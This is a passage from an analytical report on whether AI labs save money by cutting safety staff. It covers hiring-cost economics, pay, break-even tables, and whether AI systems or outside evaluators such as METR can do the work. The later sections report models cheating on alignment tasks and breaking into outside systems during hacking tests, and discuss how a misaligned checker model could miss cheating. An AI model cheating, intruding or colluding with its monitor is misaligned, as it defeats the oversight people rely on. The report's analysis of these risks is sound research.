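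A careless cut could nevertheless lead a lab to violate SB 53. If a lab promised in its framework to run certain tests before each release, then dismissed everyone who could run them, releasing its next model would break that promise. The lab could avoid this by weakening the framework first, but only publicly. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than some AI specialists earn in a year, so bad publicity would probably deter a lab more than the fine.

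The law also protects employees who assess or manage critical safety risks if they report a serious danger. It covers reports to California's attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the power to investigate. It does not list outside evaluators such as METR, so this part of the law would not by itself protect a researcher who took concerns to one.

The labs' frameworks mostly assign responsibility and contain little about staff numbers. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal advisory group reviews test results and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, with oversight by a board committee. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy made one executive responsible for carrying it out, including by allocating sufficient resources. The board can therefore question that executive about a cut. But the company chooses the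 executive and can rewrite the policy, so this protection is weakest when the company's leaders want to save the money.

Neither the EU code nor SB 53 requires a lab to get approval before cutting safety staff, whereas the most serious changes at a British nuclear site can require it. A regulator could require approval without setting a headcount. If it also required labs to record who does each safety task, it could check whether a team that a lab said it had moved was still doing its old work.

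## The cost of rehiring AI safety specialists

No AI lab has published what it spent to replace a safety researcher it had let go. Economists know more about the cost of hiring ordinary skilled workers, especially in Switzerland and Germany, where researchers regularly ask employers how much time and money they spend on new recruits.

### Hiring costs in ordinary labour markets

Aepli, Muehlemann and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Hiring Costs for Skilled Workers on Apprenticeship Training*, divide the cost of a new employee into three parts:

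cost of a hire = search + adaptation + disruption

Search costs cover adverts, interviews and agency fees. Adaptation costs are the output lost while the recruit gets up to speed, plus any formal courses. Disruption costs are the working time that colleagues spend teaching the recruit. Suppose a recruit produces 60% of a colleague's output in the first month and improves by ten percentage points each month, reaching full output after four months. The recruit averages 75% over those four months, so the employer loses a quarter of four months' pay, or one month's pay.

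By this method, filling a skilled job costs about a quarter of a year's salary in Switzerland and a third in Germany. *Hiring costs and labor market tightness* (Muehlemann and Strupler Leiser, 2018) puts the Swiss average at 16 weeks of pay, while *The costs of hiring skilled workers* (Blatter, Muehlemann and Schenker, 2012) reports 10 to 17 weeks, depending on firm size. *The Structure of Hiring Costs in Germany* (Muehlemann) gives a lower figure for Germany of just over eight weeks.

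Search is the smallest part of the cost of hiring, at 21% of the total in Switzerland (Muehlemann and Strupler Leiser) and 16% in Germany (Linckh, Muehlemann and Pfeifer 2024, *Beggars cannot be choosers*). An employer that counted only recruiters' fees would therefore miss about four fifths of the cost.

These surveys still give much lower figures than the study of German workers' deaths, which put the replacement cost at 65% to 278% of a year's salary. The surveys value lost output at the worker's wage, so they understate the loss if the worker is worth more than that to the firm. They also mostly cover people with vocational training. Blatter and colleagues found that costs generally rise with the skill a job requires, so a researcher should cost more to replace.

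Hiring several people at once raises the cost of each hire. In Muehlemann's German data, 1% more hires raised total hiring costs by 1.3%, which implies that a firm hiring twice as many people pays about 23% more per hire. In Switzerland, one additional hire could cost up to 24 weeks of pay. A lab that dismissed a whole team and later wanted to rebuild it would face these higher costs and have few people left to teach the recruits.

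Hiring costs also depend on how scarce workers are. Aepli and colleagues found that Swiss firms that had trouble finding skilled staff had 25% higher hiring costs than other firms in 2009 and 47% higher in 2016. German firms that couldn't fill a job within eight weeks had 58% to 75% higher costs. Linckh and colleagues found no sign that German firms raised starting pay when workers were scarce. Instead, the firms accepted less able recruits and spent longer training them.

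Hiring costs less in a slump. Blatter and colleagues estimate that a rise of one percentage point in the unemployment rate lowers average hiring costs by more than 5%, so a five-point rise might lower them by about a quarter.

*Job recruitment and vacancy durations in Germany* (2017) quotes an estimate that American employers took an average of about 20 working days to find someone for a job between 2000 and 2011. That excludes the time between the new hire accepting the job and starting it. In Aepli and colleagues' data, the share of German firms that could not fill a skilled job within eight weeks rose from about a quarter in 2012 to about half in 2017.

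### How often people return to an old employer

Rehiring laid-off staff, known as recall, avoids much of this expense, and it is common. Using American survey data from 1990 to 2013, Fujita and Moscarini (2017) found in *Recall and Unemployment* that more than 40% of workers who became unemployed returned to their last employer. Many had expected to return because their employer had told them the layoff was temporary. Among workers who found work again, about 85% of those on temporary layoff returned to the same employer, compared with about 20% of those who had been given no prospect of return.

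Counting temporary layoffs, about 64% of workers who had been with their employer for at least three years returned, compared with 34% to 44% of those with less than a year. Frontier labs have grown so quickly that many of their staff are in the second group. Fujita and Moscarini also cite a study of mass layoffs in Massachusetts in the early 1990s, in which employers recalled only 4% of the workers. That study may be a better guide to what happens when a lab closes an entire team.

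Recalled workers stayed with the employer longer than new recruits, which is some reassurance for a lab worried that rehired staff would soon resign. A worker's chance of recall fell quickly the longer they were unemployed. In recessions, the chance of recall fell by less than the chance of finding a new employer, so recalls made up a larger share of hiring.

The 20% figure is hard to apply to AI specialists, because Fujita and Moscarini counted only people who had not worked anywhere else in the meantime. A dismissed alignment researcher would probably have another job within months, and the lab would have to persuade them to leave it.

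OpenAI has shown that a lab can rehire staff who have left. In January 2026 it rehired Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz from Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026) quotes an OpenAI executive as saying that the move had taken several weeks to arrange.

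OpenAI probably paid a lot to rehire three former employees from Mira Murati's startup. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) quotes a former OpenAI researcher as saying that people were getting "insane packages" to return. Better access to chips and a clearer business plan may also have attracted them. None of the three worked mainly on safety, and OpenAI had not dismissed them, so they had less reason to resent it than laid-off staff would. The case shows that former employees will come back from a competitor, but it doesn't show that a lab could rehire its safety researchers cheaply.

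### The number of safety specialists

About 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, twice as many as in 2022, and another 500 or so worked on policy and related subjects. If the technical group kept growing at its long-run rate of 21% a year, it would have reached about 750 by autumn 2026. These estimates cover organisations known for safety work, so they probably miss many academics who do similar research without calling it AI safety, as well as several Chinese groups.

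Estimates for individual labs vary widely. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) gives a rough count of safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* reports Olson's total as about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%. About 200 of them were at OpenAI, but the estimate of 600 technical specialists worldwide includes only 15 there. The gap is too large to come from hiring alone, so the two counts must be based on very different definitions of safety work.

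The labour market is tiny even by the larger estimates. If one lab dismissed 50 technical specialists and wanted to replace them two years later, it would need to hire the equivalent of about 7% of a field of 750 people. Most of those people would already have jobs, and many would have the wrong speciality or too little experience.

### Pay and the time needed to fill a post

Stories about AI pay are a poor guide to the cost of replacing an evaluator, because they mostly concern a few people who make models more capable. For example, Meta reportedly offered some researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and in a few cases more than a billion, according to Kahn and Goldman.

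Safety salaries are much lower, but still very high. In 2025, labs in San Francisco commonly advertised salaries of roughly $300,000 to $500,000 for alignment researchers and $300,000 to $400,000 for security engineers. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness at $555,000.

Employees also receive shares, which can be worth more than their salary. *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) reports that OpenAI expected to spend $6 billion on stock pay in 2025. That is about $1.3 million for each of its roughly 4,500 employees. A few huge awards probably raise the average, so a typical safety researcher may get far less.

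Offers to capability researchers affect the pay of safety researchers, because some alignment researchers could do capability work too. Someone who knows how to train a model not to cheat also knows a good deal about making it more useful. A lab that wants to rehire such a person may have to match an offer for a capability job.

No lab publishes how long its safety vacancies last. OpenAI filled its preparedness job about six weeks after advertising it, by hiring Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic. The post was well known and well paid, and the chief executive publicised it himself, so less prominent vacancies could take longer to fill. The hire also moved the vacancy to another lab, so if several labs tried to rebuild at once, they couldn't all fill their posts this way.

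### Shares, resignations and non-competes

Employees usually have to wait before the shares in their pay belong to them, a process called vesting. A common arrangement spreads a grant over four years, with nothing vesting in the first 12 months. OpenAI cut that first wait to six months in April 2025 and removed it in December. Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) reports that xAI made a similar change in the summer of 2025.

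Suppose a researcher has a share grant of $2.4 million over four years, or $50,000 a month. If the researcher left or lost the job after 11 months, they would get nothing under the 12-month rule but keep $550,000 without it. OpenAI said it wanted new employees to take risks without worrying about losing their jobs before receiving any shares. Ending the wait also means that dismissing a recent recruit saves the lab less, and that a recruit can leave sooner without losing everything.

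AI safety specialists with unvested shares are expensive to poach, because a rival usually has to compensate them for the shares they give up by leaving. When a lab lays off a specialist, it normally cancels those shares, so a rival can hire that person for less. If the lab later wants to rehire them, it may have to compensate them for unvested shares the rival has since granted.

Ordinary resignation rates differ between labs. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, reported in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. At a constant annual rate, that is a loss of about 11% a year at Anthropic and 18% at OpenAI. The figures cover all staff, not just safety staff, and predate OpenAI's latest changes to stock pay. If these rates applied to safety staff, a team of 100 would lose about 11 people at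 Anthropic and 18 at OpenAI during a one-year hiring freeze.

A non-compete clause, which bars an employee from joining a rival for some time after leaving, could keep former staff available for rehiring. California doesn't enforce such clauses against ordinary employees, and since 2024 state law has also barred employers from trying to enforce ones signed elsewhere. A researcher OpenAI dismissed in San Francisco could start at Anthropic the next day, but couldn't take confidential information along.

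British courts will enforce a non-compete if it goes no further than necessary to protect the employer's legitimate interests. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind used non-competes of up to a year for some staff in Britain and paid them during that time. In November 2025 the British government asked for views on limiting or banning non-competes.

Paying a dismissed researcher not to work for rivals for a year would cancel most of the saving from the dismissal. The lab would do better to keep employing the researcher. Non-competes can also delay rebuilding a team, because a lab that recruits from a British rival might have to wait a year for the new employee to start.

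### Training newcomers

Beginners are much easier to find than experienced researchers. Many enter the field through fellowships, which are temporary research placements under a mentor. These programmes were expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, several times the number of technical specialists working in 2025. Many of the programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* calls MATS the largest programme of its kind in the world. MATS takes more than 100 fellows at a time, at least three times a year, and about 80% of its earlier participants went on to work in AI safety. At that rate, 300 fellows a year would add about 240 people to the field. Shorter and less selective programmes probably place a smaller share of their participants.

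A lab could quickly fill junior posts from this supply, but new researchers need supervision. People who can direct a project and teach others are already scarce, so many organisations hire only juniors who can work almost independently. If a lab dismissed its senior researchers, the fellowships would take years to produce replacements.

The programmes also compete for experienced people. In August 2026 MATS was looking for someone to help double its staff by filling more than 40 posts a year, according to *Recruiting Lead* (2026). Not all of those posts need researchers, but the field also lacks good research managers.

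Fellowships depend partly on donations and on mentors from the labs. An industry-wide downturn could reduce both just as the labs stopped hiring. Fewer trained newcomers would then be available when the labs needed them again.

### Security engineers, evaluators and alignment researchers

Security engineers have the widest choice of employers, since banks, cloud companies and governments all hire them. A lab can recruit from the same employers, so it doesn't depend on the small AI safety field. A recruit from a bank would still have to learn how researchers use model weights and which kinds of traffic are normal.

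Because security engineers have a wide job market, those dismissed during an AI slump could settle into well-paid jobs outside the industry, and the lab could not count on rehiring them. Few fellowships teach information security, and demand was already strong in early 2026, when nearly half of the AI lab vacancies on the careers site 80,000 Hours called for information security skills.

Evaluators have fewer potential employers. In 2025 METR had about 30 technical staff, Apollo Research (another evaluation organization) about 20, and Britain's AI Security Institute about 50. These employers generally pay less than a frontier lab, which would help a lab rehire its evaluators. But some evaluators might prefer to stay outside the labs, where they can publish criticism of a model without its developer's approval. Software engineers are much more numerous and can learn to run established tests,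 so a lab could replace part of its evaluation team with them.

Alignment researchers are probably the hardest to replace. Few employers can offer them access to unreleased models, and those that can are mostly the lab's competitors. A dismissed researcher could join one of these, move to a nonprofit or switch to capability research. In any of these jobs, their knowledge of the old lab's models would go out of date within about a year.

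### Will dismissed staff come back?

The cost of rehiring safety specialists depends largely on whether rivals have hired them since the layoffs. Safety researchers already move between labs for reasons other than pay. In May 2024, after two leaders of OpenAI's alignment work resigned, Lazzaro (2024) suggested that distrust of the company might be helping Anthropic and others recruit.

People who chose safety work because they feared dangerous AI may see a layoff as proof that the lab doesn't share their concern. A signing bonus might not change their minds, particularly if they already hold valuable shares. The lab could offer other terms, such as a protected computing budget or the power to delay a release, but executives may find these harder to accept than a higher salary.

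Many former safety staff would be less demanding about returning. Researchers need models and chips, and those who care about reducing the danger from AI may want to work wherever the most powerful models are. A new chief executive, or a public promise about how the lab would treat safety staff, could also make returning easier. There is no data on how many would accept an offer to come back.

An industry-wide slump would probably make rehiring easier, as Fujita and Moscarini's findings on recessions suggest. But a slump also lowers the value of a lab's shares, so the lab would have to grant more shares to offer the same pay.

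Rehiring is cheapest near the bottom of a slump, when a lab has the least money to do it. By the time its revenue has recovered, its rivals will probably be hiring again. Recruiting early could save money for a lab with spare cash, but not for one that had dismissed people out of desperation.

### Break-even length for two specialists

The break-even formula divides the cost of dismissing and replacing someone by the yearly cost of keeping that person. Two examples use assumed figures and leave out any harm that occurs while the post is empty. In the first, an alignment researcher costs $1.2 million a year: $400,000 in salary, $720,000 in shares and $80,000 in benefits and taxes. In the second, a security engineer costs $600,000 a year, including $320,000 in salary.

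In the low case, the lab finds a good replacement during a slump without raising pay. In the high case, it has to hire from a growing competitor. All amounts are in thousands of dollars.

| Assumption | Alignment researcher, low | Alignment researcher, high | Security engineer, low | Security engineer, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severance: three months' salary | 100 | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Search | 20 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
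| Signing payment | 0 | 600 | 0 | 100 |
| Higher pay, counted for two years | 0 | 600 | 0 | 120 |
| Output lost during ramp-up | 100 | 600 | 25 | 150 |
| Colleagues' teaching time | 50 | 300 | 25 | 50 |
| **Total** | **270** | **2,300** | **150** | **580** |
| **Break-even length** | **2.7 months** | **23 months** | **3 months** | **11.6 months** |

The low case assumes that an alignment researcher takes four months to reach full output, averaging 75% of it until then, and needs half a month of a colleague's time for teaching. The high case assumes a year at an average of 50%, three months of a colleague's time and a 25% rise in pay. For a security engineer, the low case assumes two months at 75% and half a month of a colleague's time, and the high case assumes six months at 50%, one month of a colleague's time and a 10% rise in pay.

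In a one-year downturn, dismissing the alignment researcher would save the lab $930,000 in the low case but cost it an extra $1.1 million in the high case. Dismissing the security engineer would save $450,000 in the low case and $20,000 in the high case.

Competition with other labs accounts for most of the difference in the researcher's case. Without the signing payment and the higher pay, the break-even length in the high case would fall from 23 months to 11. Rehiring the same person from a rival would avoid the search, ramp-up and teaching, but not the extra pay, and would bring it to 13 months. If the lab rehired that person at the old salary, the only cost would be the severance, which it would recover in one month.

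Counting the harm from an empty post changes the comparison between the two jobs. If the lack of a security engineer adds a 1 in 4,200 chance each year of a theft that costs the lab $1 billion, the expected harm is about $240,000 a year, so dismissal saves only $360,000 a year. The break-even length for the engineer rises to 5 months in the low case and about 19 in the high case. If some of the alignment researcher's work can wait, and the delay costs the lab $120,000 a year, the researcher's range rises only slightly, to 3 to 26 months. Neither calculation includes harm to people outside the lab.

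Only about $40,000 of the alignment researcher's monthly cost is cash, so a lab short of money would need two and a half months of savings just to recover the severance.

The assumptions are too uncertain to support a rule, but they show what a lab should find out before cutting staff. The most useful facts are whether its rivals are hiring, how long its last few recruits took to become fully productive, and which former employees would take a call from their old manager.

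### The AI market and the general labour market

The replacement costs below exclude severance, and the AI figures for them come from the assumed cases above.

| | General labour market | AI safety specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement cost as a share of a year's pay | About 15% to 33% in employer surveys; 65% to 278% in the study of German workers' deaths | 14% to 183% for the alignment researcher; 12% to 83% for the security engineer |
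| Time to find someone | About 20 working days in the United States, 2000 to 2011 | About six weeks for one senior post at OpenAI; no wider figures |
| Return to the former employer | About 20% of workers after a permanent layoff, if they find work again | No known rate; OpenAI won back three people who had left, none of them mainly safety staff |
| What employers do when workers are scarce | German firms accept weaker recruits and train them for longer | Labs offer more pay and release shares sooner |
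| Supply of recruits | Varies by occupation and region | Many beginners, few people able to supervise them |
| Effect of a slump | One point more unemployment lowers hiring costs by more than 5% | Probably cheaper if every lab shrinks; little help if rivals keep growing |

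## Whether AI systems and outside evaluators can fill the gap

The break-even calculations assume that a lab will eventually need people to do the old work again. If AI could do most of that work by the end of a downturn, the lab might never have to pay to replace the staff it cut. The submarine yards and NASA had no prospect of AI taking over the work, so their experience can't show whether a lab will need to rehire.

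### AI systems as researchers

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 AI models with 24 human experts at choosing experiments. The eight tasks were small research problems in areas such as selecting training data and making a model resist malicious prompts. The expert or model being tested only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI model wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one AI chip. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt set the standard.

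Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard. If the best expert needed all 40 hours to reach a certain score, the model would typically reach it in about 17. The plausible range is 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was probably more efficient than the experts, but by an uncertain amount. An attempt cost $282 on average for the model and $9,123 for an expert, including pay. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

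These results could appeal to a lab in a downturn, because a researcher who needs half as many experiments also needs half as much computing time. But the test leaves out several parts of a safety researcher's job:

- **Choosing the problem.** Jaffe and Sherburn gave every participant a fixed problem, whereas an alignment researcher often has to notice that something is wrong in the first place.
- **Working without a score.** Participants could check their progress with a fast and reliable score. When the researchers withheld it on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell by about half. With so few tasks, chance could explain the drop.
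- **Deciding whether a result is real.** The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

The models also produced no fundamentally new methods in 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified. The experts produced none either, so this doesn't show that people would have done better.

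*METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), a letter from Anthropic to a British parliamentary committee, reports METR's finding that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR estimated, with much uncertainty, that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. Safety problems are often poorly specified, so AI may speed up safety research less.

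### AI systems doing safety work

A similarly named test, TASTE, described on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, deals directly with safety research. Its creators had Claude Opus 4.6 generate research proposals and asked experienced safety researchers to rate them. The finished test has 92 pairs of proposals, and a model has to pick the one in each pair that the researchers preferred. Human researchers agree with the test's answers an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, scored 60%, which is not clearly better than guessing on so few pairs.

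The researchers' first ratings hardly agreed with one another either, and agreement improved only after the researchers discussed and revised them. Experts often disagree about what good judgement about safety research is, so a lab can't easily check whether AI has it. The test also measures agreement with experts, who could be wrong about which project would succeed.

AI seems to do better when the fault is already known. Four Signals' *Anthropic’s Claude fixed all 10 alignment failures* (2026) reports that Claude fixed all ten failures but tried to cheat 2.4% of the time. The lab would need a reliable way to find those attempts.

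AI is probably most obviously useful for searching records. After Claude models broke into outside companies' systems during hacking tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity for similar cases. A first scan picked out 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). At one minute per transcript, reviewing those 9.2 million would have taken one person more than 75 years of full-time work.

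However, an earlier, smaller search, also by AI agents, had missed a group of relevant transcripts. Anthropic found these in August only because it was collecting material for METR, an outside evaluator, and one contained a fourth break-in. The larger search, which AI made possible, later found all four break-ins and no others as serious.

### Why the risk is low today

In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They thought the company's evidence was far from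 adequate to rule out misalignment with confidence.

If a model is capable enough to do an alignment researcher's job, its developer can no longer rely on it being too weak to do serious harm. A lab that replaced its safety staff with such a model would need better safeguards just as it handed the model the work of building them.

The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly brief and based only on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have blocked publication but did not redact anything. A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on much more confidential data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from AI automating research was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

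A lab could answer that it doesn't need AI to replace everyone. If AI did the routine testing and searching, 10 experienced people might do what 50 do now. The lab would then have far fewer people to rehire, but it would depend more on those 10, who would be the hardest to replace.

### Work that still needs people

A test can be precise without measuring what evaluators need to know. METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that no public model METR had tested before could solve. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. METR's tests were also too easy to show the limit of what the model could do. An evaluator had to notice this, and a less careful one might have taken the hardest task in the set as the limit.

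Human reviewers also make mistakes that a second reader can catch. In February 2026 Anthropic used a staff survey to help argue that its models could not yet automate research. METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one, and that the survey was too small and loosely worded to provide much evidence. METR accepted the conclusion only because of later evidence.

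An AI system could have caught the miscounted answer. Anthropic already has Claude review its work in this way, and the company's *Risk Report* (2026) includes the model's review of the misalignment assessment. But a misaligned model's review of the evidence about misalignment might be unreliable.

Suppose an AI system completes 1,000 pieces of safety work and cheats in 24 of them, and another AI system checks them all. If the checker catches 90% of the cheating, it misses two or three cases. But suppose both systems learned from the same flawed training that certain shortcuts are acceptable, and the checker therefore approves half of the 24 cases. If it catches 90% of the rest, it misses about 13 cases in total. A test that included only cheating the checker had not learned to accept would still show that it catches 90%.

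In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn used a system based on Opus 5.5 to look for cheating, including in Opus 5.5's own attempts. The system flagged none of Opus 5.5's final submissions. They confirmed every flagged case by hand, but that could not reveal cheating the system had missed.

A lab can reduce the danger by using another company's model as the checker. This helps only if the two models have different faults, and they may share some, since models from several labs broke into real systems during tests in 2026. People could also check a random sample of the work, but as with automated moderation on social media, a system can have high overall accuracy and still miss many rare but serious cases.

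Deciding to stop a release depends more on authority than on skill. An AI system can recommend a delay, but a person has to accept the lost sales and answer to the board or a regulator if the decision is wrong. This is a reason to keep a few people who understand the evidence well enough to challenge both the AI's recommendation and the executives who want to release the model, but not a reason to keep a large safety team.

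### Employers that cut jobs for AI and regretted it

Other employers have already laid people off because they expected AI to do the work. IBTimes UK's *55% of Companies That Slashed Jobs for AI Now Regret It* (2026) attributes the figure in its title to the research firm Forrester's predictions for 2026, and says that Orgvue, a workforce analytics company, found almost the same. A caption in the article instead gives 55% as the share of companies that rehired within six months.

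The figure probably comes from a survey of more than 1,000 senior executives that Orgvue commissioned and published in 2025. About 39% said they had made employees redundant because of AI, and 55% of those, or about a fifth of everyone surveyed, said they had made wrong decisions about the redundancies. Forrester may have been repeating this result, in which case the two figures are not independent.

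Executives who admit to some wrong decisions also may not regret the whole layoff. An executive who dismissed the wrong ten people out of 100 might still be glad about the other 90. Orgvue sells workforce-planning software, so it benefits if employers believe that careless cuts are common. The survey didn't ask a similar question about ordinary layoffs, so it can't show whether employers regret cuts made for AI more often than other cuts.

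Even a reliable figure would be hard to apply to AI safety, because a lab that replaces its evaluators too early may not notice the mistake until a dangerous model is in use, and its executives might report no regret before then. The survey also predates the strongest current models, which can do more of the work than the models those employers had.

### Whether to wait for better AI

A lab that expects AI to take over a job soon can dismiss the employee now or wait until it knows whether AI can do the work. Suppose the employee is the alignment researcher from the earlier example, who costs $1.2 million a year, and the lab will know in six months. If AI can't do the job, the lab will then need a person again.

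Keeping the researcher for six months costs $600,000, plus $100,000 in severance if AI then proves good enough to do the job. Dismissing the researcher now costs $100,000 in severance, plus the cost of a replacement if AI isn't good enough. In the high case, where the lab has to hire from a growing competitor for $2.2 million, waiting is cheaper unless the lab is more than about 74% sure that AI will be good enough. In the low case, where a replacement costs $170,000, dismissing the researcher now is cheaper whatever the odds.

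These calculations leave out any harm during the six months. They also assume that the lab can tell whether AI is doing the job well, but it may need the researcher to judge that.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

A lab might instead rely on outside evaluators. Until recently, they mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can cause harm inside the lab long before the public can use it. Risk also depends on the lab's procedures, such as whether it monitors every place the model runs, and evaluators can't learn about these procedures by testing the model alone.

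In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. They have company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require them to remove sensitive information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as other evaluators it works with.

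This gave METR more freedom than it had before. METR worked unpaid on its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary (METR, 2026).

OpenAI followed in November with four organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Each works within an agreed scope. The terms for two of them show how narrow and short the work can be:

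| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months | Six weeks |
| Main question | Do models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls? | How well do OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking? |
| What the staff examine | Training, evaluations and use inside the company | Alignment tests that OpenAI runs on its models after their main training |

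Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that its team of six is allowed to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can tell whether a reassuring report followed a thorough search or a restricted one. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also sets out the conditions for its staff, who work at OpenAI's offices.

In September, Sam Altman promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the actual programme as apparently much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI chose credible partners for valuable work but did not keep Altman's promise.

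Even when evaluators have broad access, the public may learn little. In its November assessment of how AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic told the British parliamentary committee that the redactions protected commercial secrets that could help other developers, and accepted that they made METR's work hard to verify.

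Evaluators also have no agreed method to apply. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI might try to escape human control. Without established rules like those accountants use to check a company's books, AI evaluators often have to rely on judgement, which makes their work harder for others to check when the evidence is secret.

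### What evaluators cannot take over

Outside evaluators can find a weakness, but they don't normally fix it. If METR reports that a lab's monitoring misses certain agents, someone at the lab still has to extend the monitoring, change the training or secure the model weights. The lab also decides whether to act on the report.

Evaluators also rely on the lab's own staff for much of their information. For the Mythos 5.1 assessment, METR used Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, its answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of its internal team. If a lab dismissed the people who produce and explain such data, outside evaluators would have less to examine. Outside evaluation therefore works best alongside an internal safety team and is a poor substitute for one.

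Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, firmly argues that it is not, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time and because METR is too small and isn't independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff.

The doubts about independence are reasonable, but METR's social ties have not stopped it from publicly criticising Anthropic's evidence several times. Its size is a more serious problem, because it was already small in 2025 and has since taken on work inside two labs. Apollo Research was even smaller, and a team of six would have been nearly a third of its technical staff that year.

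The evaluators need many of the same skills as the labs' own safety teams, and METR's disclosure suggests that the two groups already overlap socially. Because the field is so small, an evaluator that expands quickly will probably have to recruit some people the labs also want. In a downturn, METR or Apollo Research could hire people a lab had dismissed and keep their skills in the field, but only if the evaluators had enough money of their own to expand.

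Former lab employees might not be able to evaluate their old employer straight away. OpenAI's programme includes conflict-of-interest disclosure and cool-off periods, and strict rules on either would limit who could do the work. When the downturn ended, the lab might want to hire the same people back from an evaluator, which would rebuild its safety team partly by taking staff from the organisation checking it.
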